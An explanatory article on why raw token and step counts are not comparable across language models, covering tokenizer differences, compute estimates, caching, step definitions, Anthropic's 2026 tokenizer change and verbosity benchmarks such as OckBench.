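# Why raw token and step counts are not comparable across language models

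## What tokens and steps count

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It reads and writes text in tokens, each usually a word or part of a word, and people most often measure how much a model has done by counting them. Many models now also work as agents, which means that software runs the model repeatedly on one task and carries out the actions it outputs, such as searching or editing a file. For agents, people also count steps, which are roughly the number of these rounds needed to finish the task.

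Companies bill by the token. Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, often give every model the same allowance of steps or tokens, and people who run agents cap both so that a stuck agent stops spending money. Counts are easy to get because the provider reports them after each request, and reading them requires no knowledge of the model's internals. But counts from different models are not on a common scale. The same number of tokens from two models can differ in how much text they hold, how much computation they took and how far they advanced the task.

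### One short request

Before a model reads a request, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens by a fixed procedure, which differs between model families. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that an English token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. "Red" and "red" can become different tokens, and so can "red" with and without a space before it.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, shows the usage record of one small request, which had 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens. The network processes all 75 input tokens in a single run, called a forward pass, which also produces the first token of the reply. That token then goes onto the end of the input, and the network runs again to produce the next one, repeating this until the reply is complete. The request therefore took about 1,186 forward passes, and the first of them handled all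 the input. According to Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, providers charge most for output because the model has to generate it one token at a time.

Of the 1,186 output tokens, 1,024 were reasoning tokens, which a model writes while working towards an answer and which OpenAI does not show to users. The other 162 tokens were the answer, perhaps 120 words long. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens at the output rate, and any cap a programmer sets on output covers both the reasoning and the answer. If a request reaches that cap while the model is still reasoning, the user pays but gets no answer.

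### From tokens to computation

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training has fixed. For every token it processes, each weight in use takes part in one multiplication and one addition. One such operation on decimal numbers is a FLOP, the usual unit of computation, and the rule of thumb follows directly:

FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) uses this form of the rule. Active parameters are the weights that the model uses for one token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, so the active parameters can be less than half of the total. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Mixtral-8×7B, which uses two of its eight sub-networks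 for any one token.

The request above totals 1,261 tokens. Processing it takes about 25 trillion FLOP on a model with 10 billion active parameters and about 250 trillion on one with 100 billion, but the usage record would show 1,261 tokens in both cases.

The rule is only a first approximation. It assumes that each active weight works once per token, which fails for models that repeat some of their layers. It also leaves out attention, the part of the network that relates each token to all the tokens before it. Attention needs arithmetic that involves no weights, and the amount grows with the length of the text. Prucs and colleagues put this extra cost, for a prompt of P tokens and a reply of G tokens, at

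4 × d × L × (P² + G × P + G(G + 1)/2)

where L is the number of attention layers and d is the model's width (how many numbers represent a token inside the network). For a short request the term hardly matters. With the dimensions of Meta's Llama-2-70B, which has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, it would add about 1% to the cost of the 1,261-token example. But once some 53,000 tokens of text stand before it, a new token costs a model of that shape as much in attention as in everything the simple rule covers. Long-running agents pass that length routinely.

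Cached input has the opposite effect. The network computes intermediate results for each token it reads, and a server can store them. If a later request opens with the same text, the server loads the stored results and runs the network only on the new text. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026), a study of how servers handle agents, measured the time saved on an 8-billion-parameter model in the middle of a session, with 21,600 tokens of context. Reading the input took about 2 seconds without the stored results and about 0.15 seconds with them. The input count was the same in both cases, so "tokens processed" in the rule has to mean tokens that went through the network, which a raw input total doesn't measure.

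### Calls, steps, tool calls and actions

An agent session alternates between the model and outside software. A model call is one request to the model and its complete reply. A tool call is a request in that reply for outside software to do something, such as run a program. The harness, the software around the model, carries out the tool calls and returns the results in the next model call.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, documentation for an agent-building kit, describes a session in which the user asks for some failing tests to be fixed. The first model call returns a request to run the tests, and the second returns a request to read two files. The third returns requests to edit a file and rerun the tests, and the fourth returns a report of success with no tool requests.

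The number of steps in the coding session depends on how a step is defined. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), a study of the researchers' own daily use of coding agents, defines a step as one model call plus any tool calls it produces. Anthropic's limit on turns does not count the closing call, because it used no tools. In *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark of research work, the "step budget" is a maximum number of tool calls. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, for a benchmark of unfamiliar games, counts only inputs that affect the state of the game, which excludes tool calls, reasoning and retries that do not. A comparable rule for the coding session would count only the edit.

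| What counts as one | Total for the session |
|---|---|
| Model call with its tool calls (Zhu and colleagues) | 4 |
| Model call that uses tools (Anthropic's turn limit) | 3 |
| Tool call (*EpiBench*) | 5 |
| Change to the environment (by analogy with ARC Prize) | 1 |

The choice of unit also changes how an agent should behave. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) uses two kinds of budget for agents that operate simulated apps by writing code. Under the step budget, a block of code counts as one step however many app requests it contains, and the agent is urged to put several requests in each block. The other budget counts every app request, so grouping them saves nothing. *R³-Bench* (2026) sets its budget in executed commands, because a single reply may contain none, one or several. Failed commands count toward the budget, but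 planning in prose does not.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long tasks on a desktop computer, shows how far the units can drift apart with the model held constant. Claude Opus 4.8 ran under a limit of 500 steps, once with a single tool call allowed per step and once with several. These are averages per task:

| | One tool call per step | Several per step |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 190.5 | 103 |
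| Tool calls | 190.5 | 481.8 |
| Output tokens | 259,500 | 224,000 |
| Tasks completed | 18.5% | 20.6% |

The agent with several calls per step did about half as much work by step count, two and a half times as much by tool calls, and about 14% less by output tokens. It finished slightly more of the tasks.

Even with one agreed definition of a step, a shared cap can limit one model and barely affect another. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark in which several agents with conflicting aims work on computers, capped each round at 20 steps. Claude Opus 5 reached the cap in 0.5% of rounds and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 89.2%. Doubling the cap raised Gemini's pass rate from 3% to 13% and Claude's by 1.8 percentage points. Gemini used much of the extra allowance to reread the same files and repeat commands, so the 20-step cap only partly explains its low score.

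### Reading the same history again

A model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness usually resends the original request, every earlier reply and every tool result with each call. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the transcript is 100,000 tokens long after 50 steps. But the first call processes 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the last 100,000, so the total input is 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.55 million tokens. At 100 steps the transcript is twice as long, but the total input is 10.1 million tokens, about four times as large.

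*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an exact rule for forecasting an agent's bill: tokens added to the history are billed again as input on every later call. A 2,000-token file that enters the history with 40 calls still to come adds 80,000 tokens to the input total. The same file adds only 2,000 if it is opened just before the last call. Reasoning tokens are a partial exception because some systems drop them from the history after use, in which case they count only once, as output.

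The 2,000-token figure is close to what Zhu and colleagues measured in 4,265 sessions with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. When the history grew between steps, it grew by an average of 1,719 tokens in Claude Code and 1,838 in Codex. Over all the sessions, the models read 54.9 billion tokens and wrote 187 million, a ratio of nearly 300 to 1. Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, found ratios between 52 to 1 and 357 to 1 in four Microsoft products. So almost all the tokens in an agent's "total tokens" figure are tokens the model read, and most are tokens it had already read in earlier steps.

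How much computation the re-reading takes depends on the cache. If the server had cached everything in the 50-step example, the network would have processed each of the 100,000 tokens once, and putting 2.55 million into the rule of thumb would overstate that part of the work by a factor of about 25. With no cache, 2.55 million would be the right number. Real systems fall at different points between these extremes. Arya and colleagues found that the cache supplied 80% of the input in Microsoft's Deep Research agent and 27% in its Enterprise Chat. A million input tokens therefore included roughly 200,000 that needed fresh processing in Deep Research and 730,000 in Enterprise Chat. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) lists fresh tokens and cache reads in separate columns because they do not represent comparable computation.

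The simple sum also assumes that the full history is kept, but harnesses often trim it. Arya and colleagues found that 90.9% of the Deep Research sessions with more than one call had at least one call with a shorter input than the call before it. Their records don't show the cause, but plausible ones are summarizing old material to save space and switching to another model with a narrower job. Two agents that take the same number of steps can therefore have very different input totals because of harness decisions unrelated to either model.

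### What a count might stand for

People usually quote a token or step count as a proxy for the text produced, the computation done, or the progress made on the task. In each case below, we can check whether equal counts came with equal amounts of any of these.

A token count most directly measures text, but only output tokens are text the model produced, and the reader may see only a small part of them. Estimating computation from a token count requires at least the size of the model and the state of the cache. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe in *AgentTTS* that customers tend to care about money and researchers about FLOP. To compare models of different sizes, the paper converts every budget into the number of runs a 3-billion-parameter model could make on a standard short task with the same computation. On that scale, one answer from a large model can use as much computation as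 a batch of answers from a small one.

Token and step counts are least reliable as measures of progress, even within a single model. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times each on 500 real programming problems. On average, the longest of the four runs used about twice as many tokens as the shortest, and in extreme cases runs on the same problem differed thirtyfold. Accuracy rose a little from the shortest run to the next and then levelled off. In the longer runs, the agent kept reopening and re-editing the same files. Prucs and colleagues tested models without tools on mathematics and science questions and found that 97% of the models used more computation on wrong answers than on right ones.

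## New tokenizers in Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5: more tokens for the same text

In 2026 Anthropic changed the tokenizer of its Claude models, and some texts that used to take 100,000 tokens now take about 146,000.

### Building a vocabulary from pairs

A tokenizer works from a fixed list of tokens called its vocabulary. Most developers build this list by byte-pair encoding, which Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) call the dominant method in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*. The method starts with a vocabulary of single characters (or bytes, the units in which computers store text) and a large sample of text. A program finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in the sample, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new symbol, and replaces the pair with that symbol throughout the sample. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

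Suppose the sample contains "the" ten times, "then" four times and "hen" three times. The pair h+e occurs 17 times, t+h 14 times and e+n 7 times, so the first merge creates "he". Now t+he occurs 14 times and he+n 7 times, so the second merge creates "the". If the developer stops here, the vocabulary is t, h, e, n, he and the. To split the word "then", the tokenizer starts with t-h-e-n and applies the merges in the order they were created. The first merge gives t-he-n and the second gives the-n, so the word takes two tokens. A third merge would have joined the+n, and "then" would take one token.

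The sample text matters as much as the number of merges. If "hen" had occurred ten times and "the" three times, the second merge would have created "hen", and "the" would take two tokens (t-he) instead of one.

In real vocabularies, the first merges save the most tokens. Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer has 128,000 entries and averages 4.57 bytes of English per token (a byte of English is nearly always one character). When Limisiewicz and colleagues disabled 90% of the vocabulary, the average fell only to 3.71, which means about 23% more tokens for the same text. Most of a large vocabulary can also be devoted to languages other than English. In *TokLens*, Chiu (2026) measured 5.05 characters per token on English Wikipedia articles for GPT-2, which has 50,000 entries, and 5.01 for BLOOM, which has 251,000 entries designed to cover many languages.

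### The change at Anthropic

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said the model's new tokenizer would turn the same input into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the content. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted the tokens in Anthropic's system prompt for Opus 4.7. He got 7,335 tokens with Opus 4.7 and 5,039 with Opus 4.6, a ratio of 1.46, which is above Anthropic's stated range.

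Claude Sonnet 5 followed in June, and Anthropic said it produces about 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6 for the same text. In *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*, Willison (2026) counted the tokens in four documents under both models. The last column below shows how much of each kind of text, measured in old tokens, fits under a cap of 100,000 new tokens.

| Document | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 | Ratio | Old tokens under a 100,000 cap |
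|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights, English | 2,356 | 3,341 | 1.42 | 70,500 |
| The same, Spanish | 3,572 | 4,747 | 1.33 | 75,200 |
| The same, Mandarin Chinese | 3,334 | 3,360 | 1.01 | 99,200 |
| 4,279 lines of Python code | 44,014 | 56,113 | 1.27 | 78,400 |

The system prompt went from 5,039 tokens to 7,335, so for similar text, a 100,000-token cap now holds only what took about 68,700 tokens under the old tokenizer. Someone who kept that cap while upgrading cut the permitted text by almost a third, and would have had to raise the cap to about 145,600 tokens to avoid this. The same cap would hold almost as much Chinese text as before. The Chinese version of the Declaration took 42% more tokens than the English version under the old tokenizer, but the two are nearly equal under the new one because the English count went up.

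Opus 4.7's counts for these documents are all within six tokens of Sonnet 5's, so the two models probably share a tokenizer and differ only in a few fixed tokens around the text. According to Anthropic's *Token counting*, the Fable and Mythos models from 5 to 5.2 use the Opus 4.7 tokenizer too. Their token counts are in different units from those of Claude models released before April 2026.

The change affects every limit set in tokens. Anthropic warns that Sonnet 5's window of one million tokens holds less text than Sonnet 4.6's, and that an output limit chosen for the older model may cut off an equivalent answer from Sonnet 5. The new tokenizer also makes per-token prices misleading to compare. Anthropic charges $2 per million input tokens for Sonnet 5, a third less than the $3 it charged for Sonnet 4.6, but with 30% more tokens, the same text costs only about 13% less.

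### Ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text

Gaps of this size are normal between companies' tokenizers. *How Long is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compared ten tokenizers, including those of GPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and the older Claude models. It measured characters per token on eight kinds of text, using 50 samples of at least 1,000 characters for each. The most and least compact tokenizers differed by about 20% to 50% on essays, technical papers, Python code, web pages, financial tables and random identifiers. On emoji and the digits of pi, they differed by 100%, so one model needed twice as many tokens as another for the same text.

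The kind of text matters even more than the choice of tokenizer. For most of the models, a token covered nearly ten times as many characters in code or essays as in emoji. Tokens in essays covered about 25% more characters than tokens in technical papers. The common estimate of 0.75 words per token was also imprecise. On the 10,000 most frequent English words, DeepSeek and Mistral averaged closer to 0.6 words per token, while Claude and Gemini were well above 0.75 for the first 5,000. For words drawn at random from a dictionary, the averages were between 0.35 and 0.45.

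Roberts and colleagues then converted the models' context limits, the most tokens each can handle at once, to a common unit. They multiplied each limit by the model's characters per token on a given kind of text, then divided by Llama 3's characters per token on essays to get a limit in "equivalent Llama 3 essay tokens". Models with the same advertised limit had different converted limits, and for almost every kind of text the converted limit was far below the advertised one.

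Anthropic's *Models overview* equates a million tokens with about 3.4 million characters on Opus 4.6 and 2.5 million on Opus 4.7. At 4.57 characters per Llama 3 token, those amounts of plain English are about 744,000 and 547,000 Llama 3 tokens, respectively.

### Differences between human languages

The gaps are wider outside English. Chiu ran 24 tokenizers on Wikipedia articles in 15 languages and divided each tokenizer's tokens per character in each language by its tokens per character in English. A ratio of 2 means the tokenizer uses twice as many tokens per character as it does in English.

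| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Chinese | Hindi | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,000 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 14.9 |
| Yi-1.5 | 64,000 | 2.3 | 8.6 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 129,000 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| BLOOM | 251,000 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 6.9 |
| Gemma-2 | 256,000 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.4 |

After adjusting for their English figures, Yi needs about 1.2 times as many tokens as DeepSeek for the Chinese articles and nearly four times as many for the Hindi ones. A conversion factor that works for two models in one language can therefore be badly wrong in another.

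Chiu's articles are not translations of each other, and a Chinese character usually carries more meaning than a Latin letter. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) avoids both problems by counting tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration, which have the same content in every language. On these texts, DeepSeek's tokenizer needs 0.84 times as many tokens for Chinese as for English. Amharic takes 6.8 times as many tokens as English with OpenAI's 2024 tokenizer and 3.8 times as many with Qwen 2.5's. Portuguese takes 0.64 times as many as English with the tokenizer of Tucano, a Brazilian model whose vocabulary comes from Portuguese text. Câmara founded a company that develops language models, but the texts and tokenizers are public, so anyone can repeat the counts.

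### More tokens, more forward passes

A higher token count means more computation, not just a different unit of measurement, because a model runs a forward pass for each token it writes. Writing out the English Declaration takes about 2,350 passes with the old Claude tokenizer and about 3,340 with the new one. For a model of fixed size, that is 1.42 times as much computation by the rule of thumb. The attention part, which grows with the square of the length, roughly doubles (1.42² ≈ 2.0).

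*Length-MAX Tokenizer for Language Models* (2025) describes a tokenizer that encodes text in fewer tokens. In experiments, small GPT-2-style models using it took 13.7% less time to generate 1,024 characters.

The passes themselves also change slightly with the tokenizer. At the end of each one, the model computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary, so a larger vocabulary means fewer passes but makes each of them more expensive. *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (2026) gives the cost as

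cost per character = (c + h(V)) / p(V)

where V is the vocabulary size, c is the cost of running the rest of the network for one token, h(V) is the cost of scoring the vocabulary, and p(V) is the average number of characters per token. As V grows, the cost per character first falls and then rises.

All this assumes the network stays the same. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, so outsiders cannot tell whether Opus 4.7 uses more or less computation per page than Opus 4.6.

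The additional passes may also be useful. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) points out that these networks compute token by token, so cutting the same text differently changes the computation. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got better at counting letters and explaining code in tests where it received the text as single characters. Limisiewicz and colleagues trained more than a thousand models of up to about 7 billion parameters and found that the best average token length gets shorter as the training budget grows. Anthropic says it changed the tokenizer because the new one improves how the model processes text. These results are consistent with that explanation, but Anthropic's announcement includes no test of the tokenizer alone.

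### Recounting in a common unit

Text lengths can be compared across models by counting characters or by running a single reference tokenizer over all the text. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) proposes charging by the character because a provider that charges by the token can earn more by reporting that the same output was split into more tokens.

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, already keeps a reference count that treats every four printable ASCII characters (unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation) as one token and every other character as a token of its own. In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville used this count to study over a million requests from customers who switched from Opus 4.6 to 4.7. The ratio of Anthropic's count to OpenRouter's rose by 32% to 34% for prompts above 10,000 tokens and by 42% to 45% for shorter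 ones. Costs rose less, by 12% to 27% for prompts above 2,000 tokens, partly because customers paid a tenth of the normal price for cached input.

The reference count also separated the new tokenizer's effect from changes in how much the model wrote. For prompts under 2,000 tokens, the median reply shrank from 302 OpenRouter tokens to 114. Anthropic's own counts would have shown a smaller drop, since the new tokenizer produces more tokens for the same text.

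Recounting requires the text itself, because no single factor converts one tokenizer's total into another's. For Opus 4.6, the ratio of Anthropic's count to OpenRouter's ranged from 1.00 to 1.30 across prompt sizes, probably because long and short prompts contain different material. An agent's history mixes prose, code, tables and program output in proportions that change from task to task. If half of a transcript's tokens under the old tokenizer were English prose and half were Chinese, Willison's ratios would give an overall increase of about 21%, which is wrong for both halves.

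The choice of reference unit can also distort comparisons. OpenRouter counts 1,000 English letters as 250 tokens and 1,000 Chinese characters as 1,000 tokens. Chiu's figures imply about 190 and 410 with DeepSeek's tokenizer, so OpenRouter's unit greatly overstates the length of the Chinese text. Characters and bytes can even give opposite rankings. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), a study of prompts in three languages, Bangla took fewer tokens than English per byte (1.11 versus 1.45) but about twice as many per character (2.93 versus 1.45). Billing by content alone would also introduce distortions. *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026) calculates that it would misjudge the cost of Tamil by at least 68% for some models.

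Willison found that a large screenshot took 4,744 tokens on Opus 4.7 and 1,578 on Opus 4.6, because the newer model accepts images at a higher resolution. A small picture took 314 tokens on Opus 4.7 and 310 on Opus 4.6. Images have no characters to count, so for requests that include them, Anthropic's free counting service is more useful than a reference tokenizer, since it can count the same request under both models. But it covers only Anthropic's models, and it rejects requests that use certain tools, including most of those Anthropic runs itself, such as web search and code execution.

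Users cannot recount the tokens in text they cannot see. In the OpenAI request described earlier, a user could recount only the visible answer, which was 14% of the output. Claude Opus 5.5 also returns its reasoning as empty text by default, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. A user could measure characters per token in the visible answer and apply that ratio to the reasoning, but this assumes that both contain the same mix of words, code and numbers, which the user cannot check.

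## Verbosity on the same problems: OckBench and tokens per task

For most text, switching tokenizers changes the token count by tens of percent, but differences in how much models write can be far larger. On one set of 200 problems, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 solved almost the same share, but DeepSeek used 26 times as many tokens.

### The OckBench problems

Du, Kang and colleagues (2025) built OckBench to compare how many tokens models need for a given accuracy, and they have since added models from 2026. They had a range of models answer questions from existing maths, coding and science collections. They dropped the questions that nearly all or nearly none of the models got right, then kept those on which token counts varied most. This left 100 questions in maths, 60 in coding and 40 in science. The token count includes both the model's reasoning and its answer.

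These are five of the 37 results. The words in brackets are effort settings, which control how long a model reasons.

| Model | Accuracy | Output tokens per question | Cost of all 200 | OckScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 86.0% | 4,692 | $28.20 | 82.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.5% | 28,582 | $142.90 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | 7,481 | $37.40 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (max) | 82.5% | 83,585 | $4.70 | 60.1 |
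| GPT-5.4 (medium) | 82.0% | 3,177 | $9.50 | 79.2 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash got one more question right than GPT-5.4. It wrote 26 times as many tokens but cost half as much, because its price per token was about a fiftieth of GPT-5.4's.

The last column combines accuracy and length in one number:

OckScore = accuracy − 10 × ln(1 + T/10,000)

where accuracy is in percent, T is the average number of output tokens and ln is the natural logarithm. The penalty is 22.4 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 2.8 for GPT-5.4. For very long outputs, each doubling costs about 6.9 points.

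The factor of 10 is a judgement about how to weigh token use against accuracy. Du and colleagues chose it partly because the resulting ranking mostly matched their expectations, such as newer models scoring above older ones and larger models above smaller ones in the same family. The score is therefore weak evidence that newer or larger models reason more efficiently. The accuracy and token columns don't depend on the factor.

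### How solid the 26-fold gap is

The gap is probably larger than it would be on ordinary questions, because Du and colleagues picked questions on which models' responses differ in length. The comparison is also between DeepSeek at maximum effort and GPT-5.4 at medium effort.

GPT-5.4's token counts for maths also look odd. They average 4,646 at low reasoning effort, 3,235 at medium and only 659 at high, although a model should write more at higher effort. The counts come from OpenAI's usage records, and providers' records are not always reliable.

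The gap is still large in the other subjects. On the science questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 both scored 75%, but DeepSeek averaged 90,834 tokens and GPT-5.4 averaged 4,308, a ratio of about 21 to 1. On coding, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.5 (medium) both scored 96.7%, but DeepSeek averaged 32,709 tokens and GPT-5.5 averaged 1,739, a ratio of about 19 to 1.

Du and colleagues also checked whether tokenizers could explain the differences. They ran several mainstream tokenizers, which they don't name, over one model's complete output, and the totals differed by at most 10%. That is less than the gaps Roberts and colleagues found on most kinds of text, and much less than the increase Anthropic's 2026 tokenizer causes on English and code, so the check probably left that tokenizer out. Including it would change little here, because even a 50% difference is small compared with a factor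 of 19.

The tokenizer matters in closer comparisons. Opus 4.6 used 3.8 times as many tokens as Opus 4.7. If Opus 4.7's new tokenizer adds 30% to 40% to the token count on this material, Opus 4.6 wrote about five times as much text.

### Tokens per task on a broader set of tests

The independent testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) runs models on a collection of benchmarks called the Intelligence Index. It divides a model's total output tokens by the number of tasks to get tokens per task. Nobody picked these tests to bring out differences in length. In the June 2026 version, half of the score came from agent tasks.

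The gaps between peers are smaller here but still large. Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026) reports average output tokens per task for three models with similar scores: about 24,000 for Thinking Machines' Inkling Small, about 45,000 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and about 78,000 for GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.4 mini, the only proprietary model of the three, wrote the most, although Du and colleagues had concluded that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are much more verbose than proprietary ones.

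In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place with a score of 53. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable used 78,000. Fable uses the newer Claude tokenizer, which accounts for some of the difference. But even if that tokenizer produces 1.5 times as many tokens as OpenAI's for the same text, Fable still wrote nearly twice as much text.

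Their step counts also differed on a test of professional work tasks, where Astra took 24 turns per task and Fable took 60. Astra's short runs may have reduced the quality of its work, since it scored slightly lower on that test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which took 45 turns.

Successive versions of a model can also differ in token use. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 used about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5 and scored four points higher. Both use the same tokenizer, so the larger count means more text. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which replaced GPT-6 Sol after a week, used 10% to 30% more output tokens. But it cost 31% less per task at maximum effort, probably in part because OpenAI had halved the price of cached input.

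The newest models are further apart in token use. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists 275 million output tokens for the whole index, against a median of 72.8 million for comparable models. Fable 5.2 has the top score, 65. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra scored 57 with 54.3 million tokens, so Fable used about five times as many for eight more points. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also identifies the models that no rival beats on both score and output tokens. All of them are OpenAI's except Fable 5.2.

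### One model at several effort settings

Token use can vary as much between one model's effort settings as between two different models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with four effort settings. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025) reports 82 million tokens for the index at the highest setting and 3.5 million at the lowest, a factor of 23, with scores of 68 and 44. The second-lowest setting scored 64, so most of the gain came from the first step up. Token use varies by a factor of 11 across Fable 5.1's five settings, with scores from 58 to 66.

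OckBench has results for GPT-5.5 at five settings. The last column shows the number of extra tokens per extra percentage point of accuracy at each setting.

| Effort | Output tokens per question | Accuracy | Extra tokens per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 260 | 26.0% | |
| Low | 1,603 | 75.0% | 27 |
| Medium | 4,692 | 86.0% | 280 |
| High | 10,018 | 88.5% | 2,100 |
| Extra high | 13,271 | 90.0% | 2,200 |

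For one model on one set of tasks, more tokens often improve accuracy, and someone choosing a setting for GPT-5.5 can learn a lot from the token count. More tokens can help because each forward pass can build on what the model has already written, so a longer output leaves room for working out intermediate results, checking them and trying a second approach.

The extra tokens improve accuracy more on some tasks than on others. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, compared models with and without reasoning on seven benchmarks. Reasoning helped most on competition maths, coding and following detailed instructions, and least on tests that mainly require recalling facts, where thinking for longer can't supply a fact the model never learned.

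DeepSeek V4 Pro already reasons at high effort. Raising it to maximum effort increased its score by 2.4 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, but lowered its score by 1.7 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The paper's efficiency figures imply that the model wrote about 1.6 times as many tokens on the first test and 2.7 times as many on the second. The 1.7-point drop is only about three questions, so it may be chance, but the extra tokens clearly didn't help much.

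### Why this does not carry over to other models

The GPT-5.5 table traces a curve of accuracy against tokens, and other models have different curves. These four models all used between 22,000 and 29,000 tokens per OckBench question:

| Model | Output tokens per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28,582 | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 26,178 | 67.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 23,554 | 53.5% |
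| MiMo-v2.5 | 22,859 | 35.5% |

The token counts alone don't show that one of these models answers more than twice as many questions correctly as another. Sometimes the model that uses more tokens is less accurate. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the smallest model tested, with 9 billion parameters, averaged 116,222 tokens and got 21.5% right. The largest, Qwen3.5-397B, used less than a quarter as many tokens and got 67.5% right.

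Running every model at the same effort label doesn't make their token counts comparable, because each company defines its own settings. On the Intelligence Index, GPT-5.6 Sol used 12 million tokens at medium effort, while Fable 5.1 used 13.1 million at low effort.

The curves differ partly because of training. Developers train reasoning models on many problems and reinforce the attempts that get the most reward. If the reward depends only on getting the right answer, a correct attempt of 50,000 tokens gets the same reward as a correct attempt of 5,000, so the reward doesn't favor the shorter one. If the developer subtracts a penalty for length, the shorter attempt gets more. The number of tokens a model typically uses therefore depends partly on how its developer weighed accuracy against length.

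Du and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that reasons at great length, using a training method called DIET. DIET penalizes length heavily on problems the model usually solves and lightly on those it usually fails, because a uniform penalty can also cut short the reasoning that hard problems need. On the OckBench maths questions, average output fell from 41,415 tokens to 23,671, while accuracy went from 14.5% to 15.5%. The tokenizer and the number of parameters stayed the same. A cap of 30,000 tokens would have been well below the model's average output before this training and well above it afterwards.

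Du and colleagues got a similar effect without further training. Qwen3-4B comes in a version that reasons at length and a version that answers more directly. They averaged the parameters of the two, giving the reasoning version a weight of 60%. Compared with the reasoning version, the blend reduced token use from 27,238 to 12,092 and accuracy from 22% to 20%.

Companies have commercial reasons to make such choices. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes both models as giving better results with fewer output tokens. A drop in tokens from one version to the next may therefore come from a new length penalty, better reasoning or both, and the count alone doesn't show which.

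### What the extra tokens contain

Some long outputs contain almost nothing useful. Wani and colleagues compared two versions of Grok 4.20 on IFBench, a test of following instructions. The reasoning version produced 48,000 output tokens and the non-reasoning version 870,000, about 18 times as many. They suspect a malfunction, such as endless repetition or a failure to stop, and they left the pair out of their averages. The case is weak evidence of how non-reasoning models normally behave. But a runaway loop uses tokens just as careful reasoning does, and a reader who sees only the total might mistake it for effort.

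In ordinary outputs the difference is harder to see. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, examined it by breaking written reasoning into separate claims. They used Tents, a puzzle about placing tents next to trees on a grid, because a program can check claims about the grid. One language model extracted the claims, and another linked each claim to the earlier ones it followed from. They then measured how focused the reasoning was:

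efficiency = (log N − H) / (log N − log S)

N is the number of claims in the reasoning, and S is the smallest number of claims needed to state the solution. H is the entropy, which measures how widely the argument spreads over the claims. The calculation starts with equal weight on each claim that rests on no earlier one, then passes that weight along the links to the other claims. If the weight is spread evenly over all N claims, H equals log N and the efficiency is 0. If H equals log S, as it would for an even spread over only S claims, the efficiency is 1. If N is 400, S is 25 and H is the same as for an even spread over 100 claims, the efficiency is 0.5.

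On the puzzles that models solved, efficiency had almost no correlation with the number of tokens (r = −0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one). This is partly because the efficiency formula adjusts for the number of claims. The more informative result is that longer outputs tended to contain more checking relative to the claims that led to the solution (r = 0.53). Such checking may catch mistakes but doesn't bring a correct solution any closer.

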